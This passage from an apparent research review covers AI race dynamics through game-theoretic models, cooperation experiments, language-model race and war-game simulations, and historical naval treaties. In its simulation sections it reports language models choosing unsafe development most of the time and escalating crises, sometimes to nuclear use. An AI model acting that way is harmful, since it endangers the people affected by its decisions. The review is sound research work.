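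Each lab divides its computing power between research to make AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, and in the model's main example a year's worth cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. A lab that goes slowly therefore reaches each stage knowing more about safety. It also spends more months with dangerous systems running, but in the main example the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra months add to it.

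Whether a lab accepts another month of delay depends on how much danger that month removes. Suppose there are three labs. By arriving a month earlier, a lab gains 0.25 per cent of what it stands to earn, because money sooner is worth more than money later. It gains another 2.5 per cent because a head start improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. That makes 2.75 per cent. But the lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so it will accept a month's delay only if this removes three times as much, or about 8.3 per cent. (The percentage refers to hazard accumulated over time, rather than to points of probability.)

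If a common rule sets one pace for all three labs and takes account of the whole danger, no lab gains a head start. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it removes as little as 0.25 per cent of the danger, one thirty-third of the threshold without the rule. The labs put 0.06 per cent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 per cent. Takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6 per cent instead of 75.

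A share of 0.06 per cent is less restrictive than it sounds, because computing power doubles every six months in the model, and after 69 months the labs have nearly 3,000 times as much as they started with. If the common rule could delay takeoff by no more than a year, it could at best lower the probability of catastrophe to 47 per cent.

Like the 75 per cent, the figure of 18 months comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose how strongly a head start affects a lab's chance of winning the prize, so that three competing labs would behave as the scenario describes. With his choice, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level. The model takes the scenario as its starting point and estimates what would change under other rules.

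It also separates the effect of the contest for the prize from the effect of the danger each lab ignores. Removing the contest first achieves 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab already counted the whole danger of its own speed, removing the contest would account for only 39 per cent of it. The share depends on the order because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that counts all of it.

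Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65 per cent of the gap to the contest. That share would fall to 44 per cent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent rather than 75. Both causes matter in either case, but the model can't show which matters more, because that depends on this probability, which nobody knows.

### More labs, under two assumptions about danger

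The effect of adding a lab depends on whether it creates new danger or only takes over part of the existing danger. The main version of Gan's model assumes that, at any given pace, the industry is equally dangerous with two labs or five, and that each lab is responsible for an equal share. Adding labs then makes each one go faster, because each ignores a larger share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

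Gan's other version assumes that each lab brings a fixed amount of danger, so that five labs at a given pace are five-thirds as dangerous as three. The last column of the table applies his formula for this case:

| Number of labs | Hurdle for a month's delay, total danger fixed | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe | Hurdle if each lab adds its own danger |
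|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 months | 81% | 7.5% |

In the main version, the race stops speeding up once there are four labs only because each lab spends a fixed 5 per cent on safety, which leaves at most 95 per cent for research.

In the last column, the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls, so that five labs are as willing to wait as two. Here each lab ignores the same fraction of the danger it creates, regardless of how many competitors it has. The prize stays the same size as more labs compete for it, so each lab has less to gain by hurrying.

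If five labs went at the pace of three, the probability of catastrophe would be about 90 per cent. Five labs go more slowly than that, but not slowly enough to stop the total risk from rising. Adding labs therefore raises the risk under both assumptions, in one case because every lab goes faster and in the other because more labs could cause a catastrophe. Gan found this for the numbers he tried and doesn't claim to have proved it in general.

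The model also assumes that each new lab has as much computing power as the others, though in reality it might compete with them for chips and staff. Gan compares his result with one by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, whose 2026 paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* starts from a fixed pool of industry resources. According to Gan, dividing that pool among more competitors shifts more of it towards speed. For a given level of danger, adding competitors therefore has an effect in the same direction in both models, although the industry's total resources grow with each new lab only in Gan's.

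### Publication, audits and restraint by one lab

If a common rule isn't possible, the best alternative in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. All labs then work from the same knowledge and finish together, so none can win the prize by hurrying. Each lab's research also speeds up all the others, which leads it to take the whole danger into account. The labs therefore slow to the same pace as they would under a common rule.

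This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams with equal and publicly known capabilities take no precautions at all. The results differ because equally capable teams in that model can still get ahead by skimping on safety, and a tiny advantage is enough to win. Gan's labs cannot get ahead this way because each lab's discoveries are immediately shared with all the others.

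In practice, labs are unlikely to publish so completely. If they publish a few months late, the contest partly returns. They may also keep their best work private, and Gan doesn't explain what would stop them. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also read the published findings.

Audits might instead raise the amount of safety work. Suppose every lab has to put 25 per cent of its computing power into safety instead of 5 per cent. Racing labs respond by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, which uses all their remaining computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent. This is a large improvement, but the same safety work would lower the probability to 4 per cent if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

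The labs respond similarly if safety research becomes more productive. When it is 25 per cent more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept their old pace, but because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Gan finds that faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of such gains. He therefore expects audits without speed limits, such as those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to reduce the danger but not to slow the race.

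If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what would be achieved if all three labs slowed to that pace.

When one lab slows down a little, its rivals don't always do the same. Each rival now has a better chance of winning the prize. A lab that already had a good chance can relax, but one that had a poor chance may find it more worthwhile to push. Gan shows that with *N* labs, the rivals slow down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is less. In his main example, the prize is worth three times as much. With two labs, the rival would slow down. With three, a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others, and with four or more, the rivals would speed up if they could.

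This suggests that setting an example works less well when there are more competitors. But the rule holds only for small changes among labs that start from equal positions, and a lab's restraint might influence rivals in ways the model leaves out, such as showing customers or governments that a slower pace is possible.

### When the one behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), also a preliminary draft, models a race between two states that share the harm from any disaster. Each state can deploy a new technology now or wait until it understands the technology better. Over time, both may learn to build more powerful versions and to build existing versions more safely. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster.

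If enmity between two states is moderate, or the one that is behind has little chance of winning, the race is most dangerous when they are level. The state that is behind waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the state that is behind has a decent chance of winning with its current technology, it may gamble on that technology despite barely understanding it. The danger then falls if it catches up, because it can deploy something just as powerful more safely. The leader may respond to a reckless rival by taking more risks itself, to win before the rival causes a disaster.

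In the first model, by contrast, the race was safest when the leader was far ahead. When capabilities were public, the weaker team could win only by skimping on safety so much that trying to win was no longer worth it. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the weaker state has a real chance of deploying first, so its carelessness matters too.

They also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 per cent, both states can hold off while the gap between them stays the same. If the leader masters the technology before the other state catches up, it can deploy it safely. If the other state catches up first, both deploy a less powerful version. But if research lowers the risk below about 17 per cent, both immediately deploy the most powerful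 version they can. A modest safety improvement can therefore leave both states worse off. In Gan's examples, faster racing cancelled only part of the gain because his labs adjusted their speed gradually, whereas here a small change can tip a state from waiting to deploying.

Stafford and colleagues report that both findings still hold with more than two states, and give numerical examples with three. If enmity is low, or the states behind have little chance, the safest arrangement is one leader with two others behind it. If enmity is high and the states behind have a good chance, it is safest for all three to be level. In cases between these, two leaders with one state behind them can be safer than either arrangement.

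The examples compare different arrangements of three states, so they don't show whether three are more dangerous than two. Stafford and colleagues suspect that they are. Two evenly matched states may both be willing to wait for AI that is powerful and safe, since each has a fair chance of building it first. With more competitors, each has a smaller chance and so less reason to wait.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, also studies waiting. Its two firms decide how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and a disaster would harm both. According to Gan's summary, they may race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities also make it harder for them to hold back. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, hiding capabilities often made teams more careful, but those teams chose only once. Firms that keep adjusting to each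 other need to see what their rivals are doing, and each firm has more to watch when it has more rivals.

The models compare as follows:

| Model | Players | Who bears the disaster | Effect of adding a competitor | Assumption that drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any number of teams | Every team | Usually more danger; less if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal | The highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster |
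| Emery and colleagues | Two teams | Both teams | Not studied | Luck helps decide who wins |
| Han and colleagues | Any number of teams | The unsafe team; in a variant, safe teams too | Unsafe behaviour wins out over a wider range of risks in a short race | One unsafe team takes the whole prize |
| Gan, total danger fixed | Any number of firms | Every firm | Each firm goes faster until it reaches its limit, and danger rises | Each firm counts a smaller part of the danger |
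| Gan, danger fixed for each firm | Any number of firms | Every firm | Firms may go slower beyond three, but total danger rises in the examples | Each newcomer brings its own danger and its own computing power |
| Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn | An industry divided among competitors | Everyone | More resources go into speed | The industry's resources are fixed |
| Stafford and colleagues | Two states, with examples for three | Every state | Depends on who is ahead; they suspect more danger | States can wait for a safer version, and one that is behind can still win |
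| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms | Both firms | Not studied | Firms keep adjusting their pace to each other |

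## Controlled experiments with people, language models and war games

The race models assume that parties respond to their rivals in particular ways. Experiments can test some of these assumptions because an experimenter can change the number of players and keep everything else the same. The players are usually students or online volunteers who can win a few pounds or euros. Their choices show how people handle a dilemma involving several others, but a government or a firm might handle it differently.

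### From pairs to groups of nine

The clearest test of how the number of competitors affects cooperation is an experiment unrelated to AI. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. Players chose whether to cooperate or defect, the laboratory counterparts of restraining and racing. In the basic version, each player earned 14 points if everyone cooperated and 10 if nobody did. A lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These four payoffs were the same for every group size because a player's earnings depended on the share of the other players who cooperated, not the number.

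About 70 people played 21 games each, with the groups reshuffled every time. Each game ended at a random time, after a minute on average, and players could change their choice whenever they liked. Cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, from 57 per cent of the time in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine.

In this experiment, cooperation by the whole group declined less smoothly, with a larger drop from three players to four than from two to three. Pairs and groups of three often reached it. Between the first seven games and the last seven, cooperation rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and by 45 points in groups of three. Groups of four or more did not improve, and hardly ever had everyone cooperating at once.

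Martínez-Martínez and Normann think the drop is due to trust. Suppose that each player either defects from the start or cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for good. Cooperating is better in the long run only if all the others have chosen to cooperate too, which becomes less likely with each extra player, as in the assurance game for many parties. Impatience can't explain the drop, because the weight that players must give to the future for cooperation to last, as in Taylor's analysis, was the same for every group size.

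They work out how much trust in each of the others a player needs. In the basic version with *n* players, it is the (*n* − 1)th root of

(1 − *δ*)/*δ*

where *δ* is the probability that the game continues for another tenth of a second, about 0.9983. A player needs to think it only 0.2 per cent likely that a single partner will cooperate. With two others the figure is 4 per cent for each, with three it is 12 per cent, and with eight it is 45 per cent.

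The formula predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. Almost anyone would trust a partner at least 0.2 per cent, yet pairs still defected more than 40 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that, under the formula, players can punish a defection within a tenth of a second, which is faster than people can react.

*Group Size and Cooperation* (Hamburger, Guyer and Fox, 1975) also found markedly less cooperation in groups of seven than in groups of three. The experiment adjusted the payoffs so that players in both group sizes faced the same monetary choices.

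### Knowing who defected

Players in a pair know who defected, but players in the larger groups of the 2025 experiment saw only what share of the group was cooperating. Anonymity, rather than group size, might therefore explain some of the drop in cooperation.

Fox and Guyer (1978), in *“Public” Choice and Cooperation in n-Person Prisoner's Dilemma*, isolated the effect of knowing who made each choice, using groups of four people. Some groups learned each member's choice after every round, while others learned only how many members had cooperated. People cooperated more when their choices were public, which Fox and Guyer attributed to accountability to the group. AI competitors know who their rivals are, but if one secretly broke an agreement, the others might not know which one, like the groups that learned only the number of cooperators.

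People in larger groups may also pay less attention to what the others do. In *Group Size and Others' Strategy in an N-Person Game*, Fox and Guyer (1977) put each of 48 men in a group with either two or eleven stooges, who played as the experimenters wanted. The men with two stooges responded to how cooperative the stooges were, but those with eleven hardly did. Gan's model gave a different reason to doubt that one lab's restraint would influence several rivals, which is that each rival might see a better chance of winning.

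Martínez-Martínez and Normann also ran sessions in which players could set a slider anywhere between full defection and full cooperation. Cooperation fell sharply, even though a nervous player could now risk less by cooperating only a little at first. They suggest that the intermediate settings escalated conflict rather than gradually building trust. This is one experiment with strangers who could not talk, but it is a reason not to assume that partial restraint will grow into full restraint.

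### When larger groups give more

Larger groups do not always cooperate less. In a public goods experiment, each person gets some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays a fixed return to each member of the group, including those who put in nothing. Giving therefore costs no more in a larger group, and each contribution produces a larger total benefit, as in the version of Zagare's game where each party's benefit did not shrink as others joined.

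*Cooperation in Small Groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) compared groups of four and eight. The larger groups contributed more when the return on contributions was low, as earlier experiments had found, but less when it was high. Groups of two and three also played the high-return version, and pairs cooperated most.

In 1994, Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams found that groups of 40 and 100 were better at providing the public good than groups of 4 and 10. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite a later experiment with 1,110 people, in which contributions also rose as groups grew from 10 to 40 to 100.

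In a prisoner's dilemma, whether larger groups cooperate more or less can depend on how the payoffs change with group size. Bonacich, Shure and colleagues (1976), in *Cooperation and Group Size in the N-Person Prisoners' Dilemma*, had 90 students play in groups of three, six and nine under three payoff rules. Larger groups cooperated more under one rule, as theory predicted, but less under the other two, which theory had not predicted. One of their explanations is that players can learn less about the rest of a large group from one member's response.

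Published safety research is more like the shared good in the public goods experiments, because a new party can use it without reducing what is left for others. Competing for a lead in AI more closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma experiments. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about racing among many parties than about sharing safety research among them, though none had players both race and share research.

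### Saving a group from a shared disaster

Some experiments have players pay to prevent a loss that would hit all of them. Manfred Milinski and colleagues published one in 2008 as a model of dangerous climate change. Groups of six students started with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds, each student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

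A student who paid an equal share would keep €20 of the €40. One who paid nothing in a group that failed would keep, on average, €4 at the 90 per cent risk, €20 at 50 per cent and €36 at 10 per cent. Ten groups faced each level of risk, and five reached the target at 90 per cent, one at 50 per cent and none at 10 per cent. Failing was the sensible choice at 10 per cent, but members of the five groups that failed at 90 per cent would have been far better off paying.

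In a 2012 study by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups of ten people could contribute money to prevent a shared disaster. Groups that knew the exact amount needed usually prevented it. Groups that knew only that the amount lay somewhere in a wide range contributed less and almost always failed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did much less harm to cooperation.

When players know the target, each player's contribution can be decisive. If the others contribute their shares and one player doesn't, the disaster follows, so contributing is in that player's own interest, which makes this an assurance game. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the target could be anywhere in a wide range, because one contribution then makes success only slightly more likely and each player would rather leave it to the others.

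Nobody knows how much safety work or restraint would be enough to prevent an AI disaster, so AI is closer to the uncertain version. But these experiments did not vary the number of players, so they can't show whether a shared disaster is harder for five parties to avoid than for two.

### An AI race between two people

Han later worked with Elias Fernández Domingos to turn the race model he had helped develop into an experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they recruited people online and asked them to imagine running companies in a technology race. Each race was between two people, and 340 participants completed the experiment.

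In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing what the other would do. Safe development moved a player forward 1 step and unsafe development 1.5 steps. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and if the players tied, they split the money.

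The winner, but not the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

The caps were 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The first two columns of figures below give the average amount each player would earn from a nine-round race, and the last gives the observed share of unsafe choices from the second round on.

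| Cap on risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

With the 10 per cent cap there is hardly a dilemma, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. With the higher caps, two unsafe players do much worse than two safe ones. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer with the 90 per cent cap than with the 60 per cent cap, but they found no difference. They also predicted that people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they were unsafe, but the results did not support this either.

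The rules of the race may help to explain why the highest cap, 90 per cent, deterred people so little. The risk of a setback is high only for a player who is unsafe most of the time. If one player is safe for all nine rounds, the other can win with a single unsafe choice. At the highest cap, that choice carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent and raises the player's average earnings from 59 units to about 99.

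Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent cap after seeing the first results. People in races with this cap made more unsafe choices than people in either of the other two conditions. But they also took part later, and 67 of the 97 in the analysis came from South Africa, compared with 24 of the 105 who had the 60 per cent cap. The differences were no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for nationality and other characteristics.

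The experiment's best-known findings were not among its predictions. People were more likely to act unsafely if their opponent had just done so. In the simpler analyses, this multiplied the odds by about 2.3, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The effect was smaller, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. Some of the effect may therefore reflect these differences between pairs rather than players reacting to each other.

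The evidence that people took more risks when they fell behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the one further behind was more likely to be unsafe in the next round. This pattern was just significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in the other (*p* = 0.113). When players had just been unsafe themselves, it disappeared or reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and don't isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

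If people do copy an unsafe rival, the three- or five-player version matters a great deal, because adding rivals could make unsafe play more or less likely to spread. With more rivals, there are more chances that somebody will be unsafe and prompt the others to follow. But each player might pay less attention to any one rival, as the men in Fox and Guyer's larger groups barely reacted to anyone. The experiment also leaves out shared risk, because a setback harms only the player who has it.

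### Language models in races of two to five

Experimenters can run many races cheaply by using language models instead of people as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gave several models the same race and had two of the models play it in groups of three, four and five. The larger races used the many-team payoff rule that Han had helped devise.

They first checked whether a model could follow the game by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It was right 97.4 per cent of the time about the rules and always right about the payoff from a single round. But it correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22.2 per cent of the time, and correctly calculated an expected payoff only 16.7 per cent of the time.

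The models in the larger races were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, which did not take this test. They may have followed the game better than Qwen, or no better. Each played against copies of itself, with these results:

| Players in each race | Unsafe choices by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices by GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models were unsafe most often with four players, but neither became steadily more or less safe as the group grew. The difference between the two models is far larger than any effect of group size. Each figure comes from only 30 races, and Pham and colleagues don't regard the comparison as a test of group size.

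The effect of rank was no more consistent. When GPT-5-nano received no description of its company's boss, it acted unsafely 20 per cent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when alone in last place. Fernández Domingos and Han reported a difference in the same direction for people. But when the prompt described the boss as someone who liked large risks, the model acted unsafely more often when leading or tied for the lead (63 per cent) than when alone in last place (50 per cent).

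Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably arises because unsafe companies move faster, so companies that were already taking risks tend to become the leaders. If so, being ahead need not make a company more reckless. The same problem affects any comparison of leaders and laggards in the races between people, where winners were unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in every position when it had no such description.

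Changing the description of the boss from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk in the gambling task was almost unrelated to how they raced, so the description works more like an instruction to these models than like a personality.

Small changes in presentation also affected the models' choices. In one test on Qwen, the options were called P and Q instead of safe and unsafe, and the story around the race varied. Some stories changed how often the model chose the unsafe option when P meant safe, but none did when Q meant safe, although the game was identical. The model had failed a test of whether it understood this version of the race.

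Even a model that followed the game perfectly might be a poor substitute for a group of people. In the two-player races, the share of unsafe choices over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People averaged 56 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54. Pham and colleagues sorted each player's sequence of moves into one of eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two. Five copies of one model are therefore more like one competitor repeated five times than like five competitors who might disagree.

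### Smaller stakes with every extra player

Adding companies to the races also reduced each one's equal share of the rewards. In each round, the companies divided a benefit of 4 units regardless of their number, and each safe company paid 1 unit for its precautions. If everyone is safe, each of two companies earns 4/2 − 1 = 1 per round, but each of five earns 4/5 − 1 = −0.2. The prize also stayed at 100, so an equal share falls from 50 with two companies to 20 with five.

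The table shows how this affects a nine-round race. The last row assumes that risk is capped at 60 per cent and that one company is unsafe in every round while the others are always safe.

| | Two players | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per round if all are safe | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Share of the prize if all tie | 50 | 33 | 25 | 20 |
| Average total if all are always safe | 59 | 36 | 25 | 18 |
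| Average total for the only unsafe company | 49 | 46 | 45 | 44 |

With two players, a company that is always unsafe does worse than it would if all players were always safe, but with three or more it does better. This is mostly because a sole winner still gets the whole prize, while the reward for tying falls as the number of players grows.

If five players had acted much less safely than two, the cause could have been either the larger number of rivals or the smaller reward for being safe. Pham and colleagues point out that the payoffs, number of opponents and prompt length all changed together, and that they had no matching two-player races for comparison.

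This setup is plausible, because a new firm entering a market of fixed size leaves less for the others to share. But the setup can't separate the fear of having more rivals from the effect of earning less, and the two would need different remedies. Better information about rivals might reduce the fear, but it wouldn't enlarge the market.

### Crises with several governments

Other simulations are even less controlled but more realistic. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues created eight fictional nations and had a language model run each of them. In each of 14 turns, the nations chose from a list of actions that ranged from sending messages and negotiating to arming, invading and launching nuclear weapons. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

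Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, and all of them escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict. The simulated nations tended to build up arms in response to each other, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. On the surface, this looks like a security dilemma among eight parties.

The eight-nation simulations are weak evidence of a security dilemma. A single model played every nation in each run, so all eight shared any tendencies it had learned from its training text, which may contain more stories about wars than about crises that ended peacefully. The number of nations never changed, so the results don't show whether two nations would have armed less. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, so the results describe early systems and are no guide to how current ones would behave.

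Later studies have mostly examined crises between two sides. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a war game about a fictional US-China crisis. The models and experts made broadly similar choices but differed on many specific actions, and the models' behaviour varied with the model and the researchers' instructions. In 2026 Kenneth Payne had newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in nearly every game. Better models have not made these simulations peaceful. Neither study tests how adding a third government would change the results.

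### Tabletop exercises on AI races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams play governments and AI companies in a race. They decide what to research, what to keep secret and whether to cooperate, while facilitators work out the consequences. The exercise mixes states and firms, which the laboratory races do not, and players can negotiate, threaten and break their word.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 of these games over four years. Races between the teams tended to be destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Even companies and governments from the same country had trouble reconciling their interests.

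These patterns are useful because they come from people who had to make decisions with several other parties in the room. The exercise can reveal a move that a two-player model leaves out, such as a firm playing its own government off against another. But the 43 games don't measure how likely a race is to end badly. The designers decided which technologies could appear and what they would do, and facilitators who knew the usual story had some influence over how each game unfolded. The players had chosen to spend a day on AI risk, and the outcome of the game had no real consequences for them.

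The conclusions also rest on what facilitators remembered and thought important. To measure the effect of an extra team, they would have to run many games with the same rules, add the team to a randomly chosen half, and have people who didn't know the study's purpose score the results.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of human players in an AI race while holding each player's stake fixed. The laboratory experiments vary the number of people but do not simulate an AI race. The AI race experiment with human players has only two, and the experiments with larger AI races have none.

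Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment could be adapted for this. If the benefit in each round were 2 units per player instead of 4 in total, a company would earn 1 when everyone was safe and 2 when everyone was unsafe, regardless of group size. A lone unsafe company's earnings would rise only from 2.4 with two players to 2.7 with five. A sole winner could still receive 100 units, and every player could receive 50 if they all tied. Some groups could be shown which players had been unsafe, and others only how many. In another version, one player's setback could wipe out everyone's earnings.

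An experiment with groups of five would need many people, because everyone in a group affects everyone else and each group therefore counts as roughly one observation. The 340 people who completed the two-player race would make only 68 groups of five, or fewer than 23 for each of the three caps on risk.

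## Historical cases of arms competition among several powers

Governments have often armed against several rivals at once, with far more at stake than players have in a laboratory race. The records often show who was responding to whom and how a third country changed the bargaining, although nobody can rerun those competitions with one country removed. Three cases are especially useful: the large navies between 1889 and 1936, nuclear weapons since the 1960s, and two nuclear treaties that many countries joined.

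### Britain's two-power standard

In March 1889 Lord George Hamilton, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the fleet should be at least equal to those of any two other countries. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said this rule had become more expensive to meet. Britain had previously faced only one considerable naval power in Europe, but four or five nations were now spending heavily, so any two of them together had more ships. Any country that enlarged its fleet could become one of the two against which Britain measured its own. Hamilton asked for 70 new ships, including ten battleships, at a cost of £21.5 million.

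That May, according to Hansard, another speaker wondered whether France would build more ships in reply, and where such a policy would end. Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, from 1890, records Hamilton reporting that new French and Russian ships had not upset his calculations. But in December 1893, according to Hansard, Hamilton, by then in opposition, warned that France and Russia would soon have 17 battleships under construction or about to be, against Britain's three.

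Hamilton's account suggests a spiral among three countries, but he was arguing for more ships, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer shook his head at the figures. Britain may also have exaggerated the original threat. King's College London's *Facing the Vortex of Militarism* mentions recent studies that attribute the 1889 programme to a "myth of British naval weakness".

Britain's naval race with Germany involved more than two countries. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) notes that fears of France and Russia drove much British building until well after 1906. By 1909 the two largest navies after Britain's were those of Germany and the United States. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) explains that the Admiralty then gave up the two-power standard because Britain could not afford to outbuild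 both countries and had no reason to expect them to become allies.

### Washington buys in Japan

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned more battleships. Britain and Japan had been allies since 1902, so Americans worried about having to face both. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing to stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many existing ones. The American, British and Japanese fleets would then stay in the ratio 5:5:3.

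Japan's strategists doubted that a fleet 60 per cent the size of the American one could win a battle in the Pacific, and its delegates held out for 70 per cent. Japan won two concessions from the United States and Britain, which Zagare interprets as the cooperating coalition in the talks. It kept its new battleship *Mutsu* and scrapped the older, smaller *Settsu* instead. The three countries also promised not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands.

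The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) sets the final limits on replacement capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It lets Japan keep *Mutsu*. It also lets the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones, though both had to scrap older ships when these were ready. Keeping all the powers in the agreement therefore meant scrapping less than Hughes had proposed.

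The promise on bases was a well-chosen concession because the United States gave up little by making it. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes believed that Congress would refuse to fund major bases in Guam and the Philippines anyway. The promise mattered a great deal to Japan because an American fleet would have to cross the Pacific without a strong base at the other end. 1914-1918-online describes it as compensation that the chief Japanese delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, won for accepting the lower ratio.

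The Americans also had a good idea of what Japan would need in order to accept 60 per cent. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, their codebreakers read Japanese cables that confirmed press reports of Tokyo's terms. Schofield's theory leaves open how much an outsider will get for joining, and in 1921 secret intelligence helped to settle how much Japan got.

### Geneva and London

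The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, so competition moved to cruisers. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, and navies began building ships up to both limits.

Britain, the United States and Japan met at Geneva in 1927 to extend the naval limits agreed at Washington. Britain and the United States agreed that their fleets should be equal, but not on what equality meant. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to protect its empire's sea routes. The two quarrelled over the number, size and guns of the ships, and no coalition formed. Zagare quotes a historian who describes the Japanese as standing by and profiting from the disagreement. In the U.S. Naval Institute's account, Japan was more active and pressed for a better ratio than it had won at Washington. That account also attributes the failure partly to political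 leaders who had not staked their prestige on success.

By 1930 Britain and the United States had found a formula for comparing large cruisers with small ones, and they made Japan an offer in London. Japan would have just under 70 per cent of American strength in the smaller classes of ship combined, but little more than 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. As a concession, the United States would not finish its last heavy cruiser until 1938, so Japan would still have 72 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935, when the powers were due to negotiate again.

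The other part was a threat to sign without Japan, which the American Secretary of State, Henry Stimson, hinted at while Tokyo argued over the offer. This would not be a threat in Zagare's game, where a power does best when it alone races. It worked in 1930 because Britain and the United States could restrain themselves towards each other and still outbuild Japan. The Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, argued that refusing would start a race Japan could not win.

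The treaties did limit some naval building. Hall calls the Washington treaty a genuine reduction in arms and credits the 1930 treaty with preventing a cruiser race between Britain and the United States. He thinks the treaties did much less to restrain Japan, which built up to the limits and evaded them where it could.

### How the naval limits collapsed

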